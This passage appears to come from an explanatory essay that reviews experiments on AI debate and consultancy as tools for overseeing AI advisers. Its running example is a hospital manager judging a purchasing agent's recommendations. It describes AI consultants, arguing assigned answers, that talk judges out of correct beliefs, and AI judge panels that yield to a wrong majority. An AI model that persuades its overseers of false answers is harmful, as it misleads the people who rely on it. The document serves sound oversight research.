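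Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions with a consultant and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics gained 7 points from debate and 5 from consultancy, and the 4.7-point gap in their final accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the advantage of debate differed between the two groups. That difference could be due to chance too (*p* = 0.13), so the results don't show that debate works less well for sceptics.

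Debate also left judges better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. By the usual formula, someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after a debate and clearly worse after hearing only a consultant. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80%.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which people know little and have only weak opinions. Their questions covered ten subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and planets outside the solar system. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one or both of two statements, one true and one false. The whole project involved 507 people in five experiments, and each person judged only once.

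Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028). Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

The two groups started 10 points apart, which complicates the comparison. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and some of its gain may be due to an unlucky start. The final scores differ by about 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

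Separating people who began with the right answer from those who began with the wrong one makes the comparison fairer. The percentages below are calculated from the figures published in both studies.

| Judges | Format | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| | Consultancy | 36% | 42% |
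| Unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 11% | 35% |
| | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |

People corrected wrong answers about as often with debate as with consultancy. Debate did better almost entirely because fewer people who were already right switched to a wrong answer. This pattern was very similar in the two studies, despite their different subjects and judges, and the unequal starting points in the second can't easily explain it. An opponent would help the hospital manager keep a sound judgment that the agent might otherwise talk her out of, but these experiments give less reason to think it would help her correct a mistaken one.

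Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same subject. For example, someone might read a debate about US policy on supersonic flights in the 1970s and then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic aircraft. Participants answered the first question correctly 50.6% of the time before reading the debate, and the second question correctly 58.4% of the time after reading it.

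The evidence for a carry-over is weak. After correction for multiple tests, the final score did not differ significantly from guessing (*p* = 1.0). Carro and colleagues note that it was almost the same as the 57.6% in the ordinary debate group, but the uncertainty in that comparison ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better. The true effect could be as large as the one on the original question, or there could be none.

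### When the adviser is usually right

Consultancy looks bad in these experiments partly because the consultant is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it an easy opponent for debate to beat. The figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a better adviser. Their judges ended up right in 83.9% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the right answer, and in 37.4% of those in which it argued for the wrong one. If the consultant is right with probability *p*, consultancy gives more accurate judgments than debate when

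$$83.9\,p + 37.4\,(1-p) > 70.1, \qquad \text{or } p > 0.70$$

If a purchasing agent makes 90 good recommendations out of every 100, these accuracy rates imply that a manager who also heard an opponent each time would make about 3 fewer mistakes on the 10 bad recommendations and about 12 more on the 90 good ones. Hearing the opponent could still be worthwhile if a bad contract costs more than four times as much as a missed good one. The estimate assumes that people would treat a reliable consultant as they treated an unreliable one, but they would probably trust the reliable one more and catch even fewer of its errors.

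Kenton and colleagues found the same trade-off with AI judges when they let an AI choose which answer to defend. When the AI argued alone, as a consultant, the judges believed it equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When a second AI argued against it, the judges were slightly less accurate if the first AI had chosen the right answer and much more accurate if it had chosen the wrong one.

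In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 participants each answer four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants had help from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model that had the right answer to three of the four questions, and were told that it was mostly right. Before talking to the model, half of the participants read arguments it had written for both possible answers.

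Reading both sides made people defer less to the model. The average shift in the group that read no arguments would move someone from complete uncertainty to about 83% confidence in the model's answer, compared with about 74% in the group that read both sides. People who read both sides were more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the no-argument group 69%, but that difference was not reliable. The model alone scored 75%. The group that read both sides had worse Brier scores than the no-argument group (0.376 compared with 0.329), so reading both sides does not always improve calibration.

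Participants in that experiment read two cases, neither of which rebutted the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this arrangement double consultancy and compares it with debate to see how much refutation adds to hearing both sides. Recchia and colleagues note that double consultancy performed best among the alternatives to debate in that work. A hospital might therefore get part of the benefit from a second system that only lists the case against each purchase, without seeing what the agent wrote.

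### Speaking last

If judges favour whoever speaks last, a rebuttal has an advantage regardless of its content. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared two debate formats. In the simultaneous format, both AIs write each round's argument without seeing the other's. In the sequential format, the second AI reads the first one's argument before replying, so it gets an extra chance to attack, and the first AI can't answer its last point.

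The sequential version strongly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. But the judge was a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and no people took part. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no right answers, so the results can't show whether the second speaker's advantage made judgments worse.

The finding is therefore weak evidence about a hospital manager. AI judges may be more sensitive to order than people are. When Khan and colleagues swapped the positions of the two answers, some AI judges often changed their verdict, while human judges showed little such bias after a debate. The experiments on message order found that human readers can favour the first or the last message, depending on the delay and on what they read in between.

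Because of the 2025 result, Carro and colleagues had their debaters argue simultaneously in the later study with human judges, and showed each round's arguments in both orders. This is a sensible way to compare two answers fairly, but it removes the defining feature of a rebuttal, which is that the second system has read the purchasing agent's message and speaks last. The hospital could give the agent a short final reply, but then the agent would have the last word.

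### More judges, or an AI judge

Individual judges are often wrong, but combining their answers might improve accuracy. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted judges into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The accuracy of the groups' majority answers rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study. Both gains were statistically significant, but they come from a reanalysis of existing answers, and the members of each group never met.

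Simple probability explains both the appeal and the risk of voting. If three judges are each right with probability *q* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

A majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever way the judges already lean, so it helps only if the debate has first made most of them right. In groups where most members started with a false belief about the general subject, the majority was still wrong more than half the time after the debate.

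Some participants discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate, but this did not have the same benefit. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), although their confidence rose from 66 to 71. A hospital that wants several opinions on a large contract would do better to have three managers read both messages separately and vote than to call a meeting.

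A third AI could also judge the debate in place of a person. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to weaker models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. Among people who actually held such a false belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

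One likely reason is that the larger models already knew most of the answers, so they learned little from the debate. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where the text was hidden from the judges, debate raised the AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Prior knowledge may also explain why GPT-4o judges did better than people on the COVID-19 claims (78.5% compared with 70.1%) when Rahman and colleagues gave them personas based on their participants. Prior knowledge won't help the hospital much, because no model will know about the recall from its training. The hospital could let a third AI read the files itself, but that AI would then be more a second reviewer than a judge of the debate.

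Using several AI judges did not reliably help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did become more accurate with discussion, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%.

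### Judges who have already heard one side

In all of these debates, people saw both sides together. They gave a first answer beforehand, but no one had persuaded them of it. The hospital manager, by contrast, would read four good reasons for the new supplier, form a view and perhaps mention it to a colleague before the second system replied. No debate experiment has tested that sequence, so the protection that debate gave to people who were already right may not extend to someone the agent has already persuaded.

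The closest evidence comes from judges who began with a confident opinion. In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers given with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those given with high confidence. Some of this difference may come from the claims themselves, since people could be surest where a false answer is most plausible. The result still suggests that a rebuttal should reach the manager before she becomes sure.

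Recchia and colleagues found something similar in a second experiment, in which people read a long answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online. Participants became more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong, and research guidance from the same model gave no overall advantage. They could look for the other side themselves, but no opponent presented it to them.

Judges were also often wrong after a full debate, about 30% of the time on the COVID-19 claims and 42% on unfamiliar science. Some errors seem avoidable. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges could stop whenever they liked. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before either debater could respond. Making them wait one more round would be a small change. Errors are harder to prevent when the judge misses a clear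 argument from the debater who is right, which happened in 38% of the debates judges got wrong.

A fairly simple change to these experiments would test a late rebuttal. One group of judges would first hear a consultant AI argue for an assigned answer, then record their own answer and how confident they were. Half of this group would then hear an opposing AI. A second group would hear both AIs from the start. Researchers could compare the judges who heard the late rebuttal with the second group to measure how much of the consultant's influence remained. Since the questions have known answers, they could also check whether the rebuttal made judges more accurate.
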